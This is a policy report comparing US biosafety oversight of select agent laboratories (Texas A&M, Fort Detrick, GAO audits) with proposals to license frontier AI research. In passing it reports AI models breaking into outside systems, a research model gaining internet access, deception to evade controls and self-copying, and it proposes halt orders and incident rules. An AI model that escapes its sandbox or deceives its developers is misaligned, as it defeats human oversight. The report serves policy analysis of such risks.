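CAISI tests frontier models for the US government, and the AI Security Institute tests them for the British government. Private groups such as METR also test them.

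*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and says the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Of the three main bills in Congress, one would place government evaluators inside the companies and the other two would rely on independent organizations. Testing before release would not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

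The newest form of outside review comes from an agreement between the White House and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed on September 29, 2026. Its four points focus on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement also covers protections against AI systems unintentionally gaining access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

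The agreement originally had no dates. On December 3, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House published deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also attributes the auditor deadline to the White House.

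The commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The value of the audits will depend on the terms of those contracts, especially whether auditors can read training logs, examine the weights, choose their own tests, interview staff privately and publish what they find. An auditor who sees only the documents a company selects could certify a company whose paperwork is in order but whose practices are unsafe, much as Dugway's staff certified live anthrax as inactivated.

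The auditors could be useful to a future licensing agency, which will need people who have worked inside these companies and know where the records are. Few such people now exist outside the industry. But the agency should choose each company's auditor itself, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired by a company has a reason to go easy on it.

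## Incident reports, suspensions and penalties

Inspectors spend only a few days a year at a laboratory, so the select agent program relies on laboratories to report their own accidents. But reporting an accident may give the program grounds to punish the laboratory.

### What laboratories must report

A theft is the unauthorized taking of a select agent, and a loss is a failure to account for one. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3*, a release is an event that exposes a worker or lets an agent past the primary barriers of the containment area, so a pricked finger counts as a release even if the worker stays healthy.

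Anyone who discovers one of these events must notify CDC or APHIS immediately by telephone, fax or email. For a theft or loss, the laboratory must also tell law enforcement. In its notice, it must estimate how much is missing and when it disappeared, and name the room it disappeared from, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. A full report is due within seven days. The laboratory must report missing material even if it is later found. Hospital and diagnostic laboratories must report too, although most are not registered.

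Under eCFR rules, everyone with access in a registered laboratory must immediately tell the responsible official about a loss, a release, a suspicious person or any sign that someone has altered the inventory.

### What the totals mean

The Federal Select Agent Program reported that it received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of thefts in 2024. Eight of the nine losses resulted from record-keeping errors, such as using up a vial without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory recovered the missing material.

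Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the releases and gave medical monitoring or treatment to 876 people, compared with 69 at registered laboratories. The likely explanation is that hospital technicians open patients' samples on an ordinary bench and learn days later that they contained an agent such as *Brucella*. A breakdown of causes in Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs*, taken from an official report, fits this explanation. Of the 193 releases it covers, 138 involved handling an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. The yearly total is therefore a poor measure of how safe registered laboratories are.

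The number of reports is also a poor measure of whether safety is improving. HHS and USDA, the health and agriculture departments, told Congress that the program received 83 reports between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. Investigators confirmed five releases and no thefts or losses. By 2024 the yearly total was 13 times as high, while the number of registered organizations had fallen by more than half. Laboratories can hardly have become that much more dangerous. The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. If incidents fell from 100 a year to 75 while the share reported rose from 20 to 80 percent, the number of reports would triple, from 20 to 60.

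None of the 2024 releases made anyone ill, and the Federal Select Agent Program knows of no deaths among laboratory workers from regulated work since 2003. That record leaves out Malcolm Casadaban, a University of Chicago geneticist who died in 2009 after infection with a weakened strain of plague, because the program excludes that strain from its rules. The record also depends on laboratories reporting infections, and Texas A&M University kept one from the program for a year.

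### The sanctions

| Sanction | What it does | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | The organization volunteers for a timetable of repairs, which the program monitors | One new plan |
| Suspension | Stops all or part of the registered work until the organization fixes the problem | None |
| Revocation | Ends the registration | None |
| Referral for fines | Sends the case to an inspector general or to APHIS investigators | One, over inventory and records |
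| Notice to the FBI | Lets the FBI decide whether to investigate | 14 |

The program can suspend or revoke an organization's registration if the organization does not comply with the rules or if public health requires it, according to FindLaw's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*. The organization must then stop using the agents, secure them and follow the government's instructions about what to do with them. It can appeal a revocation, but the revocation stays in force until the agency makes a final decision.

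The health department rules on CustomsMobile allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation for a person and $500,000 for an organization. Lying on an incident form is a crime. Notices to the FBI are mostly precautionary. Of the 14 notices in 2024, nine covered the nine losses, and others concerned a trespasser who never reached the laboratory and a suspicious email.

In 2016 GAO found that the program had not used these powers consistently. It had referred various laboratories for investigation after they failed to inactivate pathogens, but had not referred two similar incidents in 2014 at the health department's own laboratories. It had no written criteria for deciding which cases to refer. Both departments agreed to develop criteria, and the severity scale that the program now publishes partly provides them. Without criteria, a laboratory cannot predict what will happen if it reports an accident,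 and it may expect the most severe outcome.

### Texas A&M

On February 9, 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* into an airborne mist. She had a doctorate and long experience with tuberculosis, but she was neither trained nor approved to work with *Brucella*. The university did not have permission for the experiment either. Afterward she cleaned the chamber wearing loose-fitting glasses. These are adequate for tuberculosis, which people usually have to breathe in, but *Brucella* can enter through the eyes.

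CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later, GAO told Congress in 2007. They listed 47 departures from the rules but learned nothing about the experiment. The researcher fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure, and her doctor thought she had the flu. She eventually remembered the *Brucella* experiment, and a state laboratory confirmed the infection on April 16.

The infected worker told the university, which did not tell CDC. That November, GAO staff met the officials who knew about the case and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, but the officials did not mention her. The biosafety officer, an industrial hygienist with no training in biosafety, later gave GAO a report on the infection. The report was dated June 2006 but discussed events from 2007, and the university never explained the discrepancy.

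The Sunshine Project, a small group that monitored research on biological weapons, learned of the infection from documents it had obtained through public records requests. It demanded more records, and in April 2007 the university reported the case, a year late. On April 20 CDC ordered a halt to the *Brucella* work and to all experiments that made select agents airborne. It later extended the order to all of the university's select agent work, the first time it had suspended such work across a whole organization. Its investigators also found that vials and animals were missing and that people had entered laboratories without approval.

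Several workers had high levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, which suggested that they too had been exposed. The university replied that one of them had probably been exposed in an earlier job in China, and that another had always tested high. It then decided to report an exposure only if the worker developed symptoms. CDC objected that waiting for symptoms could endanger the worker's life, but conceded that the rules needed a clearer definition of exposure.

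In February 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine, then by far the largest in the program's history but only the maximum for two violations.

Neither the inspection nor the reporting rule uncovered the Texas A&M case. GAO described reasons an institution might stay silent, including bad publicity, the risk of losing grants and the common belief that an infected worker must have been careless. It pointed to aviation, where investigators study mistakes without blaming individuals, as a possible model. GAO also cited experts who said nobody knew whether Texas A&M was an exception.

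### Fort Detrick

The Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where Bruce Ivins had worked, studies Ebola, plague and other select agents. In May 2018 a storm flooded the steam plant that sterilized wastewater from its laboratories. The institute stopped work for several months and then switched to a chemical system, which was more complicated and required new procedures.

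CDC inspected the institute in June 2019. It found that the new system had leaks and mechanical faults and that staff did not consistently follow the new procedures. According to findings that The Frederick News-Post obtained, inspectors also saw a worker lean into a room of infected monkeys without the right breathing protection. In July CDC ordered the institute to stop its select agent work and suspended its registration. The Army said no dangerous material had escaped from the laboratories.

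The institute had about 900 employees. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that they were still working, but not on select agents, though some scientists feared missing their deadlines. CDC let a limited set of projects resume that November, after repairs and retraining. The institute returned to full operation in late March 2020, about eight months after the order, as COVID-19 was spreading across the country.

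The suspension showed that CDC was willing to suspend even a prestigious federal laboratory, which GAO's findings three years earlier might have led people to doubt. A fine would have achieved little, because it would only have moved money from one part of the government to another. But the suspension also had a downside for the public, because the laboratory was one of the country's main developers of treatments and vaccines against these diseases.

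### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it and said investigators had pressured him. Prosecutors charged him with 69 crimes. The jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts. Most of these concerned payments for drug trials, and three concerned a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

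Leading scientists protested that the case against Butler would discourage their colleagues from reporting missing vials. The evidence for this is anecdotal, and most of his convictions had nothing to do with plague. But the investigation began with his own report, and a scientist who finds a gap in the inventory is likely to consider that when deciding whether to report it.

### How often the program suspends a registration

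Anderson-Samways and Acharya took the count of ten suspensions or revocations from 2003 through 2016 as evidence that the program works. The number of registered organizations fell from 521 to about 300 over those 14 years. Taking the midpoint, about 410, as a rough average gives a yearly rate of

10 / (14 × 410) ≈ 0.17 percent

or about one action a year for every 570 organizations. Using 521 or 300 throughout would give 0.14 or 0.24 percent, so the rough average makes little difference.

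A rate this low is compatible with very different levels of safety. The number of sanctions is the product of three quantities:

sanctions = serious violations × share detected × share of those punished

Ten sanctions could follow from 20 serious violations if the program detected all of them and punished half, or from 1,000 if it detected a tenth and punished a tenth of those. The Texas A&M case suggests that detection was sometimes poor, and GAO found that punishment was uneven. The count of sanctions also leaves out violations that fear of suspension prevented, so a record with no suspensions could mean either that the program deterred everyone or that it never looked for violations.

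Changes in behavior after a well-known penalty would be better evidence. Reports rose greatly in the years after the Texas A&M fine, perhaps because it frightened other laboratories into reporting. But CDC was also drafting clearer guidance on what counts as an exposure, which would have raised the number of reports anyway.

### What AI developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

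| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What developers report | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception by a model | Largely the same, after amendments in 2026 | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure |
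| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

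For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005 percent of revenue, while the European maximum is $600 million, or 3 percent. Texas A&M, a public university, also paid $1 million in 2008.

SB 53 covers a company before release, as soon as it starts training a large enough model. The largest developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But most of the kinds of incident SB 53 covers are reportable only if someone has been hurt. The theft of a model's weights, for example, must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, whereas the select agent rules require a missing vial to be reported whether or not anyone falls ill.

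The main exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems probably don't qualify, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no one is known to have been hurt. The New York law probably has the same gap, because it borrows most of California's definitions.

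The European rules go further in one respect. Most of the leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice under which they should make a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself to outside computers. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It therefore applies less clearly to incidents involving unreleased research models, which are more likely than models on sale to be doing automated AI research.

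A license for that research should therefore define incidents by the boundary that was crossed, as the select agent program does, and not by the harm that followed. A developer would notify the regulator within a day if:

- it could not account for a copy of the weights
- an agent reached a system that its registration did not cover
- a model changed its own weights, training or monitoring without the required approval

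A fuller report would follow within a week. AI agents constantly run into network limits, so failed attempts to get past them could go into a log for inspectors, and only successful attempts would need a notice.

The law could also promise not to fine a developer for an accident that it reported promptly and honestly, and reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment. The Texas A&M and Butler cases both support this, because the university risked losing grants and reputation by reporting, and Butler's report led to an FBI investigation. The promise should not cover recklessness, or a developer could keep repeating the same mistake without being fined, as long as it reported each accident. And it should never prevent the regulator from suspending work that is still dangerous.

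### What a suspension would stop

In 2026 two frontier developers paused or delayed their own work. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The aim was to improve security and alignment first, and no incident had prompted the delay.

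These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop frontier training and survive, but weaker evidence about compulsory suspension, because each company chose what to stop and when to start again. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A regulator that suspended only large training runs might gain as little time.

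The direct cost of a suspension is hard to judge from outside. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle for 11 days would cost about $53 million. But the developer could use many of them to serve customers in the meantime, so falling behind competitors would probably hurt it more. That makes suspension a stronger threat to an AI company than most fines. It also means a company would fight a suspension order its rivals did not face.

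OpenAI can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. In that time, 10,000 agents each taking one action every five seconds could take 70,000 actions. A 35-second halt is fast enough for most purposes, and the longer delay comes before anyone gives the order. For example, Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

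A suspended laboratory must stop work, secure its material, and preserve or destroy that material as the regulator orders. For an AI developer, stopping work means stopping its computing jobs. Securing the material is harder than it is for a laboratory, because the weights remain on the company's computers and its staff know how to use them. The developer could encrypt the suspended model and give part of the key to an independent custodian, so that nobody at the company could load the model without the custodian. A regulator may order a laboratory to destroy a pathogen, but it should usually order a developer to preserve the weights and logs, since investigators will need them to find out what went wrong.

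During a suspension, the staff could continue much of their work, as they did at Fort Detrick. They could plan experiments, write code and try ideas on small models. They could also switch their agents to a different model, including one that anyone can download, and continue the automated research the regulator meant to stop. The order should therefore suspend the activity as well as the model. Inspectors could check compliance from the data center's job records.

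A regulator would hesitate to suspend a model that served millions of customers, and the company would know that. A license that covered only automated research and autonomous self-modification would avoid most of this problem, because the regulator could suspend the research and leave the public service running. The regulator could then restore permissions in stages, as the CDC did at Fort Detrick. AI agents might first propose changes for people to approve, then run experiments on small models, and regain permission to alter a frontier model only after outside testers had confirmed the repairs.

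## The regulator's independence and what GAO found

CDC and APHIS regulate every laboratory registered to work with select agents, and each owns some of them. GAO raised this conflict of interest in 2002 and again in later audits, in which it also examined who was overseeing the country's high-risk laboratories as a whole.

### No agency responsible for the total

High-containment laboratories operate at the top two of four biosafety levels. The United States built many more of them after the 2001 anthrax letters, when federal biodefense programs began spending about $1 billion a year on new research. For a 2009 audit, GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies to learn whether any was responsible for tracking this growth. None was, so nobody could say whether the country had more laboratories than it needed or how much risk they posed together.

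The combined risk can be large even if each laboratory's risk is small. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the program's 230 registered organizations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one such accident is

1 − 0.999^230 ≈ 21 percent

A regulator that judges each application separately could find all 230 acceptable without ever considering the total.

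GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor name one body to assess how many laboratories the country needed and their combined risk, and to set national standards for building and running them. White House staff did not respond until 2012, when they disagreed with the recommendation, and GAO closed it as not implemented. GAO also asked the health and agriculture departments to study the cost and impact of any reliability program for laboratory staff. Their analysis for the 2012 Tier 1 rules covered the effect on institutions but not on individual scientists, so GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented too.

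According to GAO's *Overlap and Duplication* (2013), more than one federal agency inspected about 15 percent of registered organizations within two years, and the Defense and Homeland Security departments often repeated what CDC and APHIS had done. An inspection took 380 hours of the laboratory's staff time on average. That is about 25 times the hours of yearly paperwork CDC estimated for each organization in 2024, so the forms are probably a small part of the burden. The agencies responded with joint inspections and had completed 47 by March 2015.

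In July 2014, a month after the anthrax accident at CDC, GAO told Congress that still no single agency was in charge, and that experts and officials considered oversight "fragmented and largely self-policing". It made no new recommendations. Congress.wiki's *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025* (2025) summarizes a House bill from October 2025 that would require the National Security Advisor to choose a single body, as GAO had asked in 2009.

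### Departments that run laboratories

In March 2016 GAO reported on eight federal departments and 15 of their agencies that owned high-containment laboratories. It checked whether they had policies on incident reports, responsibilities, training, inventories, inspections and the use of standard safety guidance. Five departments and nine agencies had gaps in these policies. Senior officials did not routinely see inspection results at five departments or incident reports at four, usually because no rule required it.

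GAO made 33 recommendations. The Department of Agriculture took until September 2020 to adopt a policy requiring its laboratories to report incidents to senior officials within two business days. The Defense Department agreed that its senior officials should routinely receive inspection results for laboratories without select agents. But under its rules the results go to each laboratory's commander or director, and the department planned no further changes, so GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented.

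### The 2017 audit

GAO published its most thorough audit of the select agent program in October 2017. It judged the program by five elements of effective oversight that it had used to review nuclear safety and the oil and gas industry. A regulator should be separate from the organizations it oversees, have the access and knowledge to review them, employ enough experts, share key information, and have the authority to make organizations comply. GAO found that the program fell short on all five. It based this qualitative assessment on documents, a meeting of 18 experts, and interviews with officials and people at 18 laboratories, which were not a representative sample.

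In 2003, CDC moved its part of the select agent program to an office with no registered laboratories. APHIS's part reported to a director whose division ran laboratories that the program inspected. APHIS changed this after 2013, but its part of the program was still in the agency's veterinary services branch.

The main safeguard was an agreement to swap inspections. From 2012, APHIS was to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and from March 2015 CDC was to lead inspections of all laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture. APHIS nevertheless led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories in 2015. One laboratory belonged to APHIS, one belonged to the department's Agricultural Research Service, and scientists from both agencies worked at the third. APHIS officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change to the agreement.

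The swap was also incomplete at CDC's laboratories, where CDC inspectors still took part in inspections because APHIS had less expertise in human pathogens. A swap can give each agency a reason to be lenient, since the other will soon be inspecting its laboratories, though GAO reported no evidence of this.

Program officials, many laboratories and some of the experts saw advantages in the arrangement. Inspectors could ask CDC scientists about unfamiliar techniques, and the program could draw on its parent agencies for money and staff. Officials said being in CDC's emergency preparedness office had helped them respond quickly to the live anthrax shipments from Dugway.

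The program had never formally assessed which laboratory activities were the most dangerous. Many experts and laboratories objected to the time inspectors spent counting vials, which cannot reveal the theft of a few cells. Some laboratories described inspectors checking that a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. The recent high-profile incidents had all been failures of safety, not security.

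APHIS officials replied that Congress had created the program for security, and that it is easier to check for a lock than to judge whether scientists handle a pathogen safely. The second point is true and explains how inspectors came to neglect safe handling, but it does not justify the neglect. Regulators in Britain and Canada do not count vials at every inspection.

**Workload.** CDC had 51 inspector positions, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11. APHIS inspectors generally spent 50 to 75 percent of their time traveling. One CDC inspection report in 2016 took 224 business days, against a target of 30. Approval of new laboratory space could take a year or more, and one laboratory lost a grant while it waited. APHIS also assigned a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems, which he was not trained to do.

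Through 2016, the program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory, and no federal laboratory had ever paid a fine. These figures alone do not prove favoritism, since most registered laboratories are not federal. But the health department's inspector general had a policy of not fining federal laboratories, reasoning that the government would gain no money and that other measures worked better.

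### The 11 recommendations

GAO made six recommendations to APHIS and five of the same six to CDC. It now lists all 11 as implemented.

| Request | What the agencies did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Document whom APHIS's program director reports to | Adopted a written procedure in April 2018, with monthly meetings with the APHIS administrator's office | The director still works for an agency that owns regulated laboratories |
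| Make sure the agencies keep to the inspection swap | Adopted a joint procedure in December 2017 and check who will lead each visit | The procedure covers APHIS's laboratories, not the rest of the department's |
| Assess the risks of the program's structure | Commissioned an outside review, which made eight recommendations in 2019, and acted on them in part | Both agencies still own laboratories and regulate them |
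| Identify the riskiest activities and focus on them | Score each organization on its size, agents and past violations | The scores rank organizations, not activities |
| Decide what to share with laboratories | Agreed to publish common violations, equipment failures and good practices | The list does not include accounts of individual incidents |
| Plan staffing and training together | Assessed needs jointly and created courses for new and experienced inspectors | GAO accepted several assessments in place of one plan |

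Two of these changes did not fully solve the original problem. The narrower swap apparently lets APHIS lead inspections of the Agricultural Research Service again, which was one of the three breaches GAO had criticized. The risk scores would also have missed the Texas A&M experiment that infected a worker with *Brucella*, because they are based on a laboratory's registration form and past violations, and the university had not registered that experiment.

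### Later audits

The inspectors general of the two departments have also audited the program. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported in 2017 that CDC had found at least one possible violation at every inspection from 2013 through 2015. This finding alone is not enough to tell whether laboratories were careless or inspectors were thorough.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over Select Agents* (2021) concluded that APHIS needed to improve the controls meant to reduce the threat to people, animals and plants. The auditors reviewed 10 of the 34 organizations registered with APHIS. One laboratory's records included 15 strains that were missing from the government's database and lacked 23 that the database listed. The database also showed one person as having unrestricted access after that person's FBI approval had expired.

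APHIS did not require inspectors to record any evidence when they marked a rule as passed, so a later reviewer could not tell whether an inspector had checked carefully. The agency also left 13 losses and 3 releases out of its reports to Congress from 2017 to 2019. APHIS officials did not count material as lost if the laboratory eventually found it, although the program's rules require laboratories to report such cases. The auditors did not choose the 10 organizations at random, so the results may not be typical of APHIS's laboratories. When they published the audit, they and APHIS had agreed on how to carry out only 3 of its 11 recommendations.

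The health department also pays for research on dangerous pathogens. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the department did not consistently tell the public how it weighed the risks of this research or how many projects involved higher-risk pathogens, and recommended that it publish this information. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation remains open.

### The British regulator

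GAO used Great Britain's Health and Safety Executive as an example of a more independent regulator. It oversees workplace safety, including at laboratories that handle pathogens, and owns none of those laboratories. Its board includes representatives of industries and trade unions, and its chief executive answers to the government's work and pensions department.

The British system reached this form after two accidents. The Health and Safety Executive began overseeing laboratories after a smallpox outbreak in 1978, but the department responsible for farming kept control of work with animal pathogens. In 2007 a laboratory accidentally released foot-and-mouth virus. The government then moved inspections of animal pathogen work to the Health and Safety Executive in 2008, and licensing in 2015.

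This separation removes the most obvious conflict, and officials told GAO that it also lets the regulator define its own budget and staffing needs. However, it does not guarantee the money to meet them. The Health and Safety Executive inspects laboratories at the highest containment level every year, but lacks the staff to visit all those at the next level. It also cannot fine or prosecute other government bodies, so British government laboratories have much the same protection from fines as American ones. The example shows that a separate regulator is workable, but it does not show that separation makes laboratories safer, because GAO did not compare accident rates in the two countries.

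Independence doesn't require a new agency. In Switzerland, where a regulator was in the same hierarchy as a laboratory it inspected, the government permanently gave that laboratory's inspections to another jurisdiction. This is simpler than the American swap because it doesn't require reciprocal inspections.

*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, proposes a regulator outside any department that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes a new agency that would run the select agent program and also have authority over privately funded and classified research. Two narrower bills from March 2025, described by GAO, would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk projects.

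### Whether the program has reduced risk

These audits examined whether the regulator had the right structure, staff and records. None measured whether the program prevents accidents or attacks. Anderson-Samways and Acharya concluded that the program had probably made the country safer, but they had no count of accidents or thefts from before the program to compare with later counts.

Such a count would be hard to find, because laboratories did not have to report thefts, losses and releases until 2003. When GAO looked in 2017, the two agencies measured success differently. CDC tracked infections among laboratory workers and how quickly it issued reports, while APHIS tracked thefts, losses and releases, and how quickly it processed amendments.

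Attacks are too rare to show whether the program has had an effect. No known lethal attack used a select agent from an American laboratory in the 23 years from 2003 through 2025. As with a run of clean tests of an AI agent, that is good evidence only against a rate above about 3/23 a year, or one attack every eight years. The 23 years before 2003 had one such attack, the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right about their source. Even if the program had no effect, a single attack in those 46 years would have had an even chance of falling in the first half.

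The better argument for the program is that it blocks some specific routes to harm. Larry Wayne Harris could not legally order plague today without a registration and an FBI check, and CDC has denied dozens of experiments on drug resistance. These barriers plausibly have some value, but nobody has estimated how much or compared it with the research lost because of the program.

The program could still produce better evidence. It could choose laboratories at random for extra unannounced inspections, then compare their later accidents with those of the other laboratories. The removal of three *Brucella* species from the list offers only a limited natural test, because laboratories no longer have to report losses and releases of those species. Researchers would have to rely on cases of human infection that doctors report to health departments.

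An AI regulator could avoid this problem by collecting data before it begins licensing. For a year before the license takes effect, Congress could require frontier developers to report security breaches, unauthorized actions by AI agents, and the number of tests and agents they run. There are too few developers to compare licensed companies with unlicensed ones, but the regulator could introduce some rules in randomly chosen data centers or projects first.

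### A government with a stake in AI

The government's conflict of interest would be wider in AI than in biology. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Energy Department laboratories develop AI models for science. In his June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump attributed American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

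A regulator inside the government could be too lenient with a company whose models the military depends on, or too harsh with one in a contract dispute with a department. It would also face the same problem as APHIS if a government laboratory began automated AI research. Swapping inspections with another agency would solve this only if that agency had the same expertise.

CAISI is the obvious candidate because it already tests frontier models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that promotes American innovation and competitiveness and has little regulatory authority. When the department renamed the center in June 2025, it also told the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center would be in an awkward position if it also had to suspend an American company's license.

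CAISI's tests are voluntary and concentrate on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. Automated AI research is not on that list. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

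There is a good argument for leaving CAISI where it is. Companies may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them, and NIST has long experience in measurement. Congress could keep CAISI as a technical laboratory and give the licensing decisions to another body. Similarly, British inspectors take scientific questions to outside committees but decide for themselves what the law requires.

The June order gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA) instead. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the NSA will run a classified process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners. The NSA has secure facilities and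 expertise in hacking. But it also uses hacking tools itself, so it may see a dangerous capability as something to acquire. A secret threshold would also be a poor basis for licensing, because a developer could not know in advance whether it needed a license.

### Staff and money

In 2024 Congress gave CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million. Britain started its equivalent with £100 million. CDC and APHIS together had about $27 million for the select agent program in fiscal year 2016.

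A licensing agency would need more than $10 million a year, but not an enormous budget. If it oversaw six developers, with six people reviewing each one's projects and eight inspectors permanently at each company, plus 50 testers, lawyers and managers, it would employ 134 people. At $400,000 each, including equipment and overhead, they would cost about $54 million a year. Computing time for tests could add a lot to this.

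Recruiting skilled staff would be harder than funding their positions. The general federal pay scale ends just below $200,000, while leading AI developers have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 before stock. Some skilled people will accept less for public work, but an agency can't count on finding enough of them. Congress has let financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission pay above the general scale, and it could do the same for an AI regulator. Borrowing engineers from the companies would be cheaper, but those engineers would be inspecting companies they would later work for.

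### Evaluators paid by the developer

Private evaluators could fill part of the gap. They can pay salaries closer to market rates, hire faster than the government and specialize in particular tests. Several working independently might also catch problems that one agency would miss. The White House agreement that requires companies to hire external auditors by the end of December relies on this approach.

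*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, tested whether auditors report leniently on the customers who pay them, using pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

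Auditing a frontier model requires more judgment than measuring smokestack emissions, so a dishonest auditor would be harder to catch. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Even so, it is unusually direct evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor affects the results. An AI regulator could copy the whole arrangement by charging developers a fee, assigning evaluators itself and repeating a random sample of their tests. The government should still make the licensing decision, because companies would put even more pressure on an evaluator that could stop their work.

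### Designing the agency

The nuclear industry provides the closest American model. Until the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. After criticism of this conflict of interest, Congress split the two jobs in 1974 and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to GAO, the NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, publishes inspection reports, and reviews its inspectors' objectivity every year.

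An independent safety regulator has a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames it for accidents but rarely for useful work that never happened. Critics have long accused the NRC of making reactors slow and expensive to build. An AI licensing law could counter this by setting deadlines for decisions and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for each refusal, with trade secrets removed.

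Separating an agency from the industry's promoters also does not protect it from the president. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. Publishing the reasons for decisions would help here too, because it would make a sudden change of policy easier to see. A requirement to tell Congress whenever an official outside the agency tries to influence a licensing decision would also help.

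License fees could give the agency a steadier budget, but because only a few companies would pay them, the agency might hesitate to suspend any of them. Companies should therefore owe the full year's fee even if the agency suspends their work.

The same agency should estimate the combined risk from all the projects it licenses. GAO could not persuade the White House to assign this task for laboratories. Ten developers might each run an acceptable number of AI agents while the total exceeded what anyone could monitor. The agency would need the authority to refuse or delay a project because of the combined risk, even if the project met every requirement.

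Government AI projects should need the same license as private ones. Inspectors with security clearances could examine classified projects. The agency would also need the power to suspend government work and a duty to tell the relevant congressional committees when it did.

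## The legal power to license AI development

The select agent program can license research because Congress passed laws in 2002 requiring two departments to do so. No federal law requires any department to license AI development. Since the summer of 2026, members of Congress, two California senators and one AI developer have made at least eight proposals to license, limit or block frontier AI.

### What existing law allows

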